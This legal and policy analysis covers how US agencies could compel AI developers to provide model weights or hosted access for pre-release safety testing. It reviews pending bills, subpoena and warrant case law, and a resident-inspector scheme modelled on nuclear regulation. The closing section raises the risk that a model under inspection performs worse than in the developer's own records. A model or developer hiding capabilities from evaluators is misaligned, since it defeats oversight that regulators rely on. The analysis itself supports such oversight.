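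The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed Senate leaders for a vote in September 2026, citing swarms of rogue AI agents that had hacked public websites. There was no sign of a vote by early December.

### The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers

Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill, private organisations would do most of the examining. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 and championed it with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Its rules vary with the size of the developer.

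A large frontier developer is one that, over three years, has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its own published safety framework. The developer would have to give the auditor access to all materials, records, personnel, systems and other information "reasonably necessary" for the audit. It could require the auditor to work on its premises, and could restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials.

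The thresholds for a very large developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. Such a developer would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge continuously whether its safeguards are adequate. The verifier would get similar access on request. The developer could impose only reasonable security rules that are "narrowly tailored" to protect its trade secrets and confidential information. The verifier would have to describe any material limits on its access in its report.

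None of these access clauses mentions weights. The bill defines "model weight" and uses the term elsewhere, for example when it requires developers to protect unpublished weights from theft, so a developer would argue that the drafters left it out of the access clauses on purpose. A verifier would answer that "systems" and "all other information" are broad enough to cover anything it reasonably needs. Both are probably partly right. A verifier that needed to read a model's activations or modify a copy could insist on doing so on the developer's computers. It would have much more trouble justifying a demand for its own copy, because a ban on removing weights looks like a reasonable way to protect trade secrets.

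The government's own access is narrower. A new commerce under secretary for AI security and the attorney general could see the verifier's full report and its "supporting materials". That phrase might cover weights if the verifier had obtained them, but officials would have no right to run their own tests. Section 5 also sets no fine for a developer that fails to share these materials. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, and refusing it could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day. The commerce secretary could separately issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, but not to examine it.

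LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed the bill before two House committees in early September. Trahan has since produced a revised version, which Hashim and colleagues report Obernolte has not formally joined. The revised version still relies on private verifiers.

### Other proposals in Congress

In the Senate, majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated a bill in the autumn. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators disagreed over who should run the tests, the issue that matters most for access. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts. By late September the talks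 had stalled, and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), which includes both sides' accounts. The senators had not published the bill's text.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of those talks. Under the framework she published on 7 October, NIST would set standards for frontier models, and both the government and outside groups would test the models continuously, according to Roll Call. The framework has no legislative text and leaves enforcement open, so it doesn't settle what a tester could demand. It could matter more in January, when Democrats take control of Congress and Cantwell may become chair.

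Two newer proposals go further. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)) and then a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. This arrangement resembles supervised work on the developer's premises and would give the government much of what it wants from a copy of the weights. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release and rely on private verifiers for the testing.

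Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. They may also need enough votes to override a veto, because Trump has called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

### State laws

Neither California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, nor New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives officials a right to test a model or obtain its weights. Both mainly require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with a similar Illinois law. Under SB 53, the framework must cover how the developer protects unreleased weights.

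These laws could still help a federal agency indirectly. If a developer's published framework shows that it has already tested for hacking ability, the agency could ask for those results by name. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from adding new duties on transparency, audits or incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three House and Senate bills now leading the debate would override stronger state laws.

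### Clauses that a sound statute needs

S. 2938 and the July version of the FRONTIER Act are the most detailed bills on access, and each lacks something the other has.

| Clause | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model | Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | Private auditors and licensed verifiers |
| Access to weights | Named, if necessary to the programme | Not named; probably on the developer's premises |
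| Timing | No deadline for the developer or the testers | Verifier reports at least every six months, and extra assessments on order |
| Objections | No procedure | A court hears the developer if the attorney general sues for a penalty |
| Protection of secrets | None specified | Developer's security rules, and an exemption from public-records requests |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day and no deployment | Up to $1 million a day per violation |

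A statute must cover the model in the example case, and a threshold of 10^26 training operations may exclude it. Training a conventional model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. At 2 trillion parameters, that is 1.2 × 10^13 operations per token, so the model would cross the threshold after about 8.3 trillion tokens. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and if this one used a tenth of them, it would need about 83 trillion tokens. The statute should therefore let the agency add a model when there is evidence of dangerous ability, such as the developer's own test results.

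S. 2938 gives the power to the secretary of energy, so another department would have to work through the Department of Energy. A sound statute names the agency that will run the test and lists hacking among the risks that agency may investigate, so the agency does not have to argue that a hacking test is really an industrial study.

**Forms of access.** The statute should name each form of access, including weight transfer, and require more justification for the more intrusive ones. The central clause could read: "Within five working days of a written demand that states its purpose, the developer of a covered model shall allow the agency to query and fine-tune the model, including a version without safeguards, on computers the developer controls. The agency may copy the model weights only if a court finds that testing on those computers cannot answer the question stated in the demand or cannot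 protect classified material." The agency in the example case could start its test after about a week, but it would get the weights only if it convinced a judge that a sealed environment at the developer's site would not protect its benchmark.

The developer needs a quick way to contest a demand without running up fines. The statute could give it three working days to object, give the court seven days to rule, and suspend the fines in the meantime. Even if the developer objected on the last permitted day and lost, the agency would have about half of its 30 days left.

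A ban on release while a demand is outstanding is a stronger incentive than a fine, because a frontier developer may find $1 million a day cheaper than a delayed launch. The ban needs an end date so that a slow agency cannot use it as an unofficial licensing requirement. The statute could bar release for 30 days from the demand and add a day for each day that the developer is late in giving access. The developer in the example case would lose almost no time by cooperating.

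If the agency obtains a copy of the weights, the statute should set the storage standard, specify who may use the copy and who pays if it leaks, and require its deletion by a fixed date. It should also exempt test results and weights from public-records requests, as the FRONTIER Act does for verifiers' reports and supporting materials.

The access power should take effect as soon as it is enacted. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply for 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues. The FRONTIER Act gives a very large developer up to a year to hire a verifier, starting when the Commerce Department licenses the first one able to take a new client. By then the developer in the example case would have released its model, and probably a successor.

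## Demanding weights by administrative subpoena

An agency with statutory authority will often start with an administrative subpoena, a written demand that it issues without a judge's approval. Courts readily enforce these demands, and a developer that refuses to hand over its own test results will probably lose. A demand for weights is much less certain to succeed, because judges developed subpoena law in cases about records such as payrolls and price lists. Even if the developer loses, the court fight can use up the 30 days in the example case.

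### From the demand to a court order

An official with delegated authority signs the subpoena. It identifies the investigation, lists what the company must produce, and sets a date and place. The agency then serves the subpoena by formally delivering it to the company.

A developer that objects to a demand for its weights should first write to the agency. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered salt producers to report in detail on how they were complying with an earlier ruling about pricing. Two companies replied that the FTC had no power to require the reports, and never asked it to narrow the order. When they later complained that the order was too broad, the Supreme Court said that courts may expect a company to make "reasonable efforts" with the agency first. A developer that considers a demand for weights excessive should therefore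 explain why and propose an alternative, such as a test of the model on the developer's own computers. If the case goes to court, the letter will be evidence of which side acted reasonably.

If the talks fail, the developer can refuse. Agencies generally cannot enforce their own subpoenas, so the agency has to petition a federal district court, usually with a sworn statement from the investigator. The judge then holds a hearing, which gives the developer its precompliance review. A developer that still refuses after the judge orders it to comply is in contempt of court, and the judge can fine it until it complies.

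Some statutes, including the DPA, also punish the refusal itself, which could deter a developer from contesting a demand. In *Reisman v. Caplin* (1964), the Supreme Court addressed a similar fear by reading the tax code's criminal penalty as not applying to someone who contests a demand in good faith. A developer would ask for the same reading of the DPA, though *Reisman* does not guarantee it.

Either side can appeal, but the first judge's view usually stands. In *McLane Co. v. EEOC* (2017), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had subpoenaed the names, addresses and Social Security numbers of workers who had taken a company's physical test. A district judge found the details irrelevant, but an appeals court considered the question afresh and disagreed. The Supreme Court held that the appeals court should have asked only whether the district judge's ruling was an abuse of discretion.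 Appeals courts therefore defer to the district judge on relevance and burden, but they still decide questions of law for themselves, such as whether the word "records" in a statute covers model weights.

### What the judge asks

To get a warrant, police must show probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that a search will turn up evidence of a crime. An agency can demand documents by subpoena without a warrant or probable cause. The Supreme Court explained why in *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), after federal wage officials subpoenaed two newspaper publishers' records of hours, pay and distribution. The publishers argued that the officials first had to show probable cause that the wage law covered them. The Court distinguished an actual search, in which officers enter and look through what they find, from a "constructive" one, in which a subpoenaed company's own staff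 collect the papers and a judge can rule before anyone is punished. Instead of probable cause, the judge must find that Congress authorised the investigation, that its purpose is lawful, and that the documents are relevant to it.

In *Morton Salt*, the Supreme Court condensed this into three questions that courts still use: whether the inquiry is within the agency's authority, whether the demand is definite enough, and whether the information is reasonably relevant. The justices compared an agency to a grand jury, which can investigate on mere suspicion or "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. An agency with the right statute could therefore demand information about an unreleased model without any evidence that the model is dangerous.

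In *United States v. Powell* (1964), the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) wanted a second look at a laundry company's tax records after the usual deadline had passed. The Supreme Court added two conditions, requiring the IRS to show that it had a legitimate purpose and did not already hold the information. The IRS also had to show that the records might be relevant and that it had followed its own procedures, but it did not need probable cause. A company can defeat such a demand by proving that the agency is abusing the court's process, for example by using the subpoena to harass the company or make it settle another dispute. *Powell* interpreted the tax code, but courts have applied its conditions to other agencies. A developer that has fallen out with the administration would rely on the rule against abuse, and it would have to prove the bad motive itself.

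Breadth alone rarely defeats a subpoena. *Oklahoma Press* cites a case in which the Supreme Court enforced a demand for a company's letters, telegrams and account books covering 15 months. But in 1924 the Court refused to let the FTC search all of two tobacco companies' papers "in the hope that something will turn up". Judges treat burden mainly as the cost of compliance and the disruption to the business, and they can adjust a subpoena's terms to reduce it. In *Civil Aeronautics Board v. Hermann* (1957), the Court upheld an order that included arrangements to minimize interference with the company's work.

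By this measure, a demand for the weights imposes little burden, since copying them takes only hours. The developer instead fears a leak. In *United States v. Cox* (1999), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas treated the exposure of trade secrets as a separate harm from the burden of producing them.

### Are weights a record?

Whether an agency can demand model weights by administrative subpoena depends on the wording of the statute. The FTC's subpoena power covers "documentary evidence". The tax code lets the IRS summon "books, papers, records, or other data". The Defense Production Act's power is broader and extends to "information".

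The closest precedents are disputes over tax software. In *United States v. Norwest Corporation* (1997), the IRS was auditing a bank holding company and demanded the program that had prepared its returns, which the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had written and licensed to about 700 companies. The Eighth Circuit held that the program counted as a "record" or "other data" because it sorted the bank's figures and applied tax rules to them, such as the cap on charitable deductions. The court rejected the bank and Andersen's argument that the program held no information about the bank and was only a tool, like a calculator. In *United States v. Caltex Petroleum Corp.* (1998), a magistrate judge in the Northern District of Texas applied the same reasoning to source code, the version of a program that people write and read.

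A developer's best reply is that this software mattered because it had produced the tax return under audit. If Caltex had calculated the tax by hand, its working papers would have shown the same choices. An unreleased model has produced nothing that the agency regulates and is itself the product. In one of the closest analogies in the older cases, the justices in *Morton Salt* wrote that the FTC's power to demand reports would stop well short of making car companies file automobiles.

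The agency would answer that weights, unlike a car, are files. They are kept in ordinary storage with the developer's other data. The judges in *Norwest* rejected the idea that a tool cannot also be a record, and the magistrate judge in *Caltex* wrote that a company's asset can also be a record.

The developer would probably win under a statute that covers only "documentary evidence". The wording "other data" favours the agency, though less than *Norwest* suggests, because the judges there were following precedents that required them to read the IRS's powers generously. Courts may read another agency's powers less generously, especially now that *Loper Bright* requires judges to find a statute's best reading for themselves. The word "information" in the DPA helps the agency, but the agency would still have to connect the weights to the administration of the act.

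Congress reacted to the software cases in 1998 by adding section 7612 to the Internal Revenue Code. The section generally lets the IRS summon the source code of commercial tax software only if it cannot reasonably check the return another way, identifies the part it needs, and decides that its need outweighs the risk of leaking trade secrets. The code must stay at the owner's premises unless the owner or a court allows its removal. The IRS must number every copy, list in advance everyone who will see the software, and return or delete it afterwards. Outside experts must agree not to work on similar software for two years. None of this applies to AI models, but a developer could cite the section to a judge as evidence of what Congress considers reasonable. An agency could reply that Congress needed to write these limits only because ordinary subpoena law lacked them.

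### Does copying seize anything?

The government seizes property when there is "some meaningful interference" with the owner's possession of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). An agency could argue that demanding a copy of a developer's weights is not a seizure, because the developer keeps its weights and can go on using and selling the model. The agency could also cite *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), in which the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not seize stereo equipment by writing down its serial numbers.

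The developer would argue that weights are valuable because nobody else has them, so a second copy takes away the right to keep others out, the most important part of ownership. Courts have not settled whether this is true of copying digital files. In *United States v. Ganias* (2014), a three-judge appeals panel held that the army had violated the Fourth Amendment by keeping copies of an accountant's computer files for two and a half years, but the full court later decided the case on another ground.

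The developer seems to have the stronger argument, because a copy of the weights, unlike a note of a serial number, does everything the original does. But the argument may not help much against a subpoena. Under the *Oklahoma Press* line of cases, the Fourth Amendment already covers a compelled handover, and the only question is whether it is reasonable. The argument matters more if officials copy the weights themselves during an inspection, or keep a copy after the test is over.

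### If queries would answer the question

The developer in the example case can point out that a hacking test needs many queries to a version of the model without safeguards, not a copy of the weights. Its lawyers would rely on two decisions from Texas.

In *Cox*, the IRS wanted the source code of 27 products from BMC Software to help it value technology that BMC had shared with its European subsidiary. The IRS's consultant planned to count how many lines had changed between versions. Experts on both sides agreed that the number of changes had no bearing on what the changes were worth, and an IRS engineer had written much the same in an internal memo. The judge refused to enforce the demand because the code was irrelevant. The IRS argued that only it could decide how to run an audit, but it still had to explain how the code would help it value the technology.

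The *Caltex* case went further, because the magistrate judge accepted that the source code was relevant and still recommended that the court refuse to enforce the summons. The IRS had made 297 requests for information in a little over two years, but only two of them came after it first demanded the code. It had backed out of a deal that would have finished the audit in three to four months. It owned a program that could check the company's figures but would not use it on the later returns. One official had said Caltex might be a "test case" for obtaining source code. The magistrate judge concluded that the IRS was trying to establish a general right to such code, and called this an abuse of the court's process.

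The agency's best authority is *Norwest*. The judges there had little doubt that the IRS could have checked the bank's return without the software, but they enforced the summons because the software only had to shed some light on the return. Justice Ginsburg similarly wrote in her separate opinion in *McLane* that the agency did not have to show a special need for relevant evidence. No general rule requires an agency to use the least intrusive method available.

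The agency therefore has the better argument on relevance, since the weights determine everything the model can do. But a judge with discretion will also consider how each side has behaved. If the developer has offered a version without safeguards on its own machines and the agency has refused to try it, the case looks like *Caltex*. If the agency has tried it and can identify what it still doesn't know, or can show that testing there would expose its classified questions, the case looks more like *Norwest*. Neither decision binds judges in California or Washington State, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have their headquarters.

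Judges also disagree on whether they can add conditions when they enforce a summons. The trial court in *Norwest* enforced the summons but restricted how the IRS could use the software. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, has held that a judge must either enforce an IRS summons as written or refuse it. A judge who followed that rule could not restrict where an agency stored the weights, so an agency that wants its demand enforced should write such protections into the subpoena itself.

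### Handing over a file and doing work

A subpoena covers things that already exist. In *Cox*, the IRS conceded that it could not summon information that a company would have to create. The weights, the developer's test reports and any logs of the model's reasoning already exist. The developer may also have a version of the model without safeguards, but if it doesn't, a subpoena is a poor tool for making it train one. A subpoena also does not clearly require a developer to build a sealed test environment, open a fine-tuning interface, or keep the model running while officials question it.

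An agency that wanted this kind of help might turn to the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their existing powers. The leading case is *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977). A judge had authorized the FBI to record the numbers dialled on certain phone lines, but the company refused to lease the FBI the extra lines it needed to do so discreetly. The Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the company to help because the company was not too remote from the investigation, its help was necessary, and the work was small and paid for. The company also regularly used similar recording devices in its own business.

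The FBI relied on the same law in 2016 when it tried to open the work iPhone of one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The county government, which employed the attacker and owned the phone, agreed to the search. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove the phone's limits on guessing the passcode. Apple objected that this would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, and that no court had the power to make a company weaken its own product. The government dropped the case when someone else unlocked the phone, so no higher court ruled on it. In a Brooklyn case that year, another magistrate judge refused a similar request, partly because Congress had considered giving the government such a power and had not done so.

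If the developer's engineers already use a version without safeguards through an internal service, giving government testers an account resembles providing the leased phone lines. The developer is also less remote from the inquiry than a phone company, because it is the subject. Building a sealed environment for classified questions is much closer to what Apple refused to do, and the developer could point to bills that Congress has not passed, as in the Brooklyn case. The agency would also need a case already before a court, such as its petition to enforce the subpoena, because the All Writs Act does not create one. The developer might also argue that forcing it to write code is compelled speech under the First Amendment, as Lu (2025) argues about decryption tools in *Compute Monitoring*, but this objection has little force against a demand for existing files.

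A court may find it easier to order a copy of the weights than a hosted test, even though the test is much less intrusive. The agency cannot readily compel the test, but the developer has good reason to offer it in exchange for keeping its weights.

### A subpoena to the cloud company

Many developers train and store models in another company's data centres, so an agency might try to get the weights from the host, though this is less likely to work than it sounds.

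A cloud host may be unable to read the weights it stores. According to Lu, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer encryption, and Amazon and Microsoft let customers keep the keys. All three also sell confidential computing, which protects data from the host while its machines are processing it. A host without the keys could hand over 4 terabytes of encrypted data that testers couldn't use. An order to break the encryption would raise the same problem as the Apple case.

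The Stored Communications Act also limits what cloud companies may disclose. The government needs anything from a subpoena to a warrant, depending on the kind of data, according to the Congressional Research Service. The act lets an agency subpoena some stored files if it notifies the customer first. But since *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which an appeals court required a warrant for a customer's emails, large providers have generally insisted on a warrant for the content of customers' files. An agency that only wants to test a model could not get a warrant, because it has no crime to investigate.

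The developer may have its own Fourth Amendment claim. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose their protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else, such as a bank. The Supreme Court limited this doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which protected months of location records held by phone companies. Lu argues that customers who encrypt their files can reasonably expect privacy in them, though some scholars disagree. The argument seems strong for weights, because a developer that stores them encrypted has not revealed them to the host.

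If an agency subpoenaed a host for the weights, the developer would probably hear about it and join the case, as Andersen did in *Norwest*. The developer would benefit from the rule, which the magistrate judge cited in *Caltex*, that courts should examine relevance more closely when an agency subpoenas a third party. Foreign law is a further problem if the weights are on servers abroad. A host is a better source of billing and usage records than of weights. It can read those records, and they could show whether a training run passed the 10^26 threshold.

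### Two drafts for the example case

Suppose Congress has given the agency the power to subpoena "records, data and other information" needed to judge whether AI models threaten critical infrastructure. A hurried official might write:

> "Produce within ten days all weights, source code, training data, documents and communications relating to any model in development, and provide a suitable environment for testing them."

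A more careful version would be:

> "The agency is investigating whether Model X can break into the networks of power companies. By the fifth working day after service, produce (1) the results and transcripts of every hacking test run on Model X since its training ended, and (2) one copy of the weights of whichever version existing today has the fewest safeguards, with the code needed to run it. The agency will withdraw item 2 if the developer lets the testers named below query and fine-tune that version on isolated computers that the developer controls. Otherwise the agency will store the copy at the secure site named below, allow only those testers to use it, and delete it within 30 days. Send objections by the third working day after service."

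| What the judge asks | Broad draft | Narrow draft |
|---|---|---|
| Is it within the agency's authority? | Doubtful, since it covers models that threaten nothing | Yes for test results; probably for weights, if "data" includes them |
| Is it definite enough? | No; it gives no versions, dates or subjects | Yes |
| Is it reasonably relevant? | Only in part | Yes for test results; arguable for weights |
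| Is the purpose proper? | Easy to attack as a fishing expedition | Yes, and the offer to withdraw item 2 helps to prove it |
| Does the government already hold it? | Nobody can tell | No, if the agency has checked with CAISI and others |
| Is it too burdensome? | Probably, because of the training data and messages | No; copying takes hours |
| Does it demand only existing things? | No; it demands a test environment | Yes; the hosted test is optional |

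A judge would probably refuse to enforce the broad draft or cut it down severely. With the narrow draft, the agency should get the test results, and it has a reasonable chance of getting the weights if the developer has turned down the hosted test. The agency would do better to send items 1 and 2 as separate subpoenas, so that a dispute over the weights does not delay the test results.

Time is a bigger problem for the agency than the legal standard. If it serves the narrow draft on a Monday, the deadline falls on day 8. Suppose it petitions the court on day 9 and the judge holds a hearing and rules within a week, which would be very fast. The developer would have to comply around day 16, leaving the agency two weeks to set up the model and test it. An appeal could easily use up those two weeks if the court pauses the order in the meantime.

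The software cases took far longer. *Cox* lasted 11 months from petition to ruling, *Caltex* nearly 19 months, and the appeal in *Norwest* ended about three years after the summons. Testing a model that is about to be released is more urgent than a tax audit, and a judge can move faster, but lawyers on both sides will want time for expert witnesses. An agency that expects a refusal should therefore have its subpoena and court papers ready on the day it first asks for access.

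## Inspecting a model on the developer's premises

It is unclear whether a subpoena can require a developer to keep a model running while officials question the model. An administrative search comes closer to allowing this, because officials enter business premises for a regulatory purpose and examine what they find there. The agency needs a statute that authorizes the inspection. If the developer refuses entry, the agency usually needs a warrant too, although this is easier to get than a criminal search warrant.

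### Why entry needs a warrant

A company has days to answer a subpoena, but an inspector who arrives in person expects an immediate answer. Until 1967, cities could prosecute people for refusing to admit an inspector who had no warrant.

That ended with the Supreme Court's *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967). San Francisco had charged a tenant who repeatedly refused to let housing inspectors into his rooms. The justices noted that he couldn't tell whether the housing code called for an inspection, how far the inspector could lawfully look, or whether the inspector had any authority. He could challenge the inspector only by risking a conviction. *See v. City of Seattle*, decided the same day, extended the warrant requirement to businesses, after a man kept a fire inspector out of his locked warehouse. The justices found it "untenable" that a physical search should escape the limits that already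 applied to subpoenas.

The same decisions made the warrant easier to get. A city that checks every building for fire risk has no reason to suspect any particular one, so a judge may approve an inspection without such suspicion if the city has reasonable standards for choosing the area. Justice Clark, dissenting, predicted that officials would print such warrants in pads of a thousand, with a blank for the street number.

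In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court applied these rules to federal regulators. An inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) asked to see the working areas of a plumbing and electrical firm in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm, which had come up in OSHA's selection process, and its president refused. The Court held that the statute allowing entry without a warrant was unconstitutional because it let inspectors decide almost freely when and whom to search. OSHA could get a warrant by showing evidence of a violation, or that it had chosen the business under a general plan with neutral criteria. It could also ask for the warrant ex parte, meaning without telling the company, so that the inspection would still be a surprise.

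The application can be fairly simple. For a 1983 inspection of Mosher Steel's plant in Birmingham, Alabama, OSHA gave a magistrate a sworn statement explaining how it had selected the plant, with its inspection plan attached, according to a Justice Department brief.

An AI agency would have trouble showing a violation, because no federal law forbids a developer to train a model that can hack, so it should rely on an inspection plan. OSHA chooses among a huge number of workplaces, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and any plan that picks one of them will look like it singles that company out. The safest plan covers every model above a stated threshold at a fixed point, such as 30 days before release. A developer that has fallen out with the administration would then have trouble arguing that the agency had targeted it.

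### Closely regulated industries

Officials can inspect some businesses without any warrant. The theory is that people who go into a trade such as selling guns know that the government watches it closely, so they can't expect much privacy at work. In the Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987), five plainclothes police officers walked into a Brooklyn junkyard, asked for the owner's licence and his record of vehicles, and found stolen cars. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for inspecting a closely regulated business without a warrant:

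1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Regulation would not work properly if inspectors had to get warrants.
3. The statute does the job of a warrant. It tells owners to expect regular inspections for stated purposes, and limits when, where and what inspectors may search.

The Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel* (2015) seemed to make the exception much smaller. Los Angeles police could demand a motel's guest register on the spot and arrest an owner who refused. The Court struck down the rule by five votes to four. It counted only four closely regulated industries in 45 years of cases (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards) and refused to add hotels. In other administrative searches, the business must have a chance of precompliance review unless there is consent, an emergency or a similar circumstance. This need not burden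 the agency much, since an officer can issue a subpoena on a simple form and a hearing takes place only if the owner objects. Rory Little's *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* also read the decision as appearing to narrow the exception.

Frontier AI wouldn't qualify as a closely regulated industry today, because developers need no federal licence. If Congress created one, with record-keeping duties, scheduled inspections and penalties, the government could rely on a passage that *Burger* quotes from *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a Supreme Court case about mines. The Court wrote there that it would be absurd if new industries such as nuclear power could never face warrantless searches merely because their regulation was recent. A model that can hack into power companies seems to pose the "clear and significant risk to the public welfare" that the Court could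 not find in hotels. In *See*, the Court also did not question licensing programmes that require an inspection before a company markets a product, which resemble pre-release testing.

The developer would answer that almost any business can serve bad ends and that the Supreme Court was looking for industries that are "intrinsically dangerous", whereas a general-purpose model is used mostly for emails and software. The developer's better argument is that inspecting without a warrant is unnecessary. Police needed surprise at junkyards because stolen cars pass through them quickly. A hacking test takes weeks and the developer has to help set it up, so taking a day to get a warrant does no harm. The developer could add that mine inspectors come at least four times a year under a fixed scheme, while a power to test any model at any time follows no regular pattern.

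A court would probably accept that a detailed licensing statute makes frontier AI closely regulated. Three of the four dissenters in *Patel* thought that even hotels qualified, and three of the five justices in the majority have since left the Court. But a court could still reject warrantless entry as unnecessary, and I expect that question to decide the case.

Congress would gain little by trying to avoid warrants. *Burger* recounts a 1970 case about a liquor dealer in which the justices disapproved a search partly because the statute punished refusal but did not authorise entry without a warrant. A licensing statute with a fast warrant procedure would work better. The licence would still be useful because a developer that accepts inspections as a condition of doing business has a weaker claim that entry took its property.

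### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. The Atomic Energy Act lets it inspect licensed activities, and its regulation 10 CFR 50.70 requires plants to give inspectors an office where nobody can watch or overhear them, with about 250 square feet as a guide. Plants must also give them "immediate unfettered access" equal to that of regular plant employees, once they show identification and follow the plant's security and radiation rules. Under a 1980 NRC legal opinion, a plant may insist on escorting visiting inspectors in its most sensitive areas, but not elsewhere.

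The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the manual in force since July, assigns two resident inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. At least one of them, or a qualified substitute, should be there every weekday. Inspectors also spend at least 50 hours a year at each site on nights, weekends and holidays, at times the plant can't predict. Resident inspectors must normally leave a site after ten years. Specialists from regional offices and headquarters help them with subjects beyond their training.

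In March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that, with others it had made or proposed, reduce routine inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. It kept the two resident inspectors at each plant and moved some of the other work off-site.

An AI agency could copy much of this. Resident inspectors would know about a model months before its release, because the developer's staff would already be using it. They could therefore arrange tests without having to rush them into 30 days. The SAFE AI Act's plan to put government evaluators inside AI companies is based on a similar idea.

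Resident inspectors would be more useful in the developer's offices, with accounts on its systems, than in the data centre. An inspector at a reactor learns a lot by watching pumps and operators, but servers look the same whichever model they are running. The engineers usually work in another building, often in another city, and the data centre may belong to a cloud company and hold other customers' data.

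Giving inspectors the same access as a regular employee would achieve less at an AI developer than at a nuclear plant, because a careful developer lets only a few of its staff access the weights. A statute should instead grant inspectors the access of a specific role, such as the engineers who run the developer's own safety tests. Reactor inspectors can also check what they see against a detailed licence, while no comparable rule defines an acceptable score on a test of a model's hacking ability.

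Two resident inspectors at each of the five developers with CAISI agreements would come to only ten people, but they would be hard to hire. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditors, the NRC lost a net of about 500 staff in two years and had not used new powers to hire directly and pay more. An AI agency would have to recruit from the same small pool as the companies it inspects.

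### Inspecting the example model

Suppose Congress has authorized the agency in the example case to inspect unreleased models, with a warrant if the developer refuses. A lawful visit could go as follows.

1. The agency gives notice on a Monday for a visit that starts the next Monday, day 8. The notice names Model X, the statute, the planned tests and the inspectors. It asks the developer to keep the current version and record its hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. A surprise visit would achieve little, because the developer needs the week to prepare a sealed test environment.
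2. The developer has until Wednesday to consent. If it refuses, the agency goes to a magistrate judge on Thursday with a sworn statement and its neutral plan, both of which it prepared before giving notice. In *Barlow's*, the government waited three months after the refusal to go to court.
3. At the door, the inspectors show their credentials and the warrant. The developer calls the agency to confirm their names, since posing as an inspector would be a good way to steal a model.
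4. Both sides go through the scope of the visit before anyone touches a computer. The Supreme Court wanted particular care where documents are involved, and refused to let OSHA inspectors browse related records without a warrant. The warrant could read: "Inspectors may test Model X for its ability to break into computer networks, using the existing version with the fewest safeguards. They may direct queries, have a copy fine-tuned on the agency's exercises, and read the records of the developer's own hacking tests. They may not examine other models, training data or customer records, or take a copy of any weights."
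5. The developer's staff type the commands, and an inspector watches the screen. This reduces accidents and keeps inspectors out of unrelated files. A hacking test involves too many steps to dictate one by one, so the inspectors hand over a script, and the staff read it and start it. If the script contains classified questions, they run it in the sealed environment.
6. Each side keeps a log of every run, with the time, the hash of the version and the settings, and both sign the two logs at the end of the day. The classified questions and answers appear only in the agency's log.
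7. The inspectors leave with scores, the transcripts they need and their notes. Weights, code and raw activations stay. The developer has one working day to mark trade secrets in the notes, but it can't edit the findings. Any working attack on real software that the model has written travels under the same protection as the classified questions.
8. If the developer objects to a request, the inspectors carry on with everything else, as OSHA's rules told its inspectors to do. The judge who issued the warrant hears the objection by phone within a day, and no fine runs in the meantime. The developer must keep the disputed version unchanged until the ruling.

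Ten working days of testing would end on day 19, leaving 11 days for disputes, repeat runs and a report. The warrant should explicitly require the developer to supply staff and computing time. An order like the one in *Barlow's*, which required the firm to let inspectors in and not interfere, would be little use to inspectors who can't start the model themselves.

### Where visits go wrong

Inspectors depend on the developer to choose the right version of the model and run it. A matching hash proves that the file hasn't changed since the notice, but not that it is the developer's most capable version or that the servers are running it. The simplest check is to repeat some of the developer's own hacking tests. If Model X does much worse in front of the inspectors than in the developer's records, they should stop and find out why.

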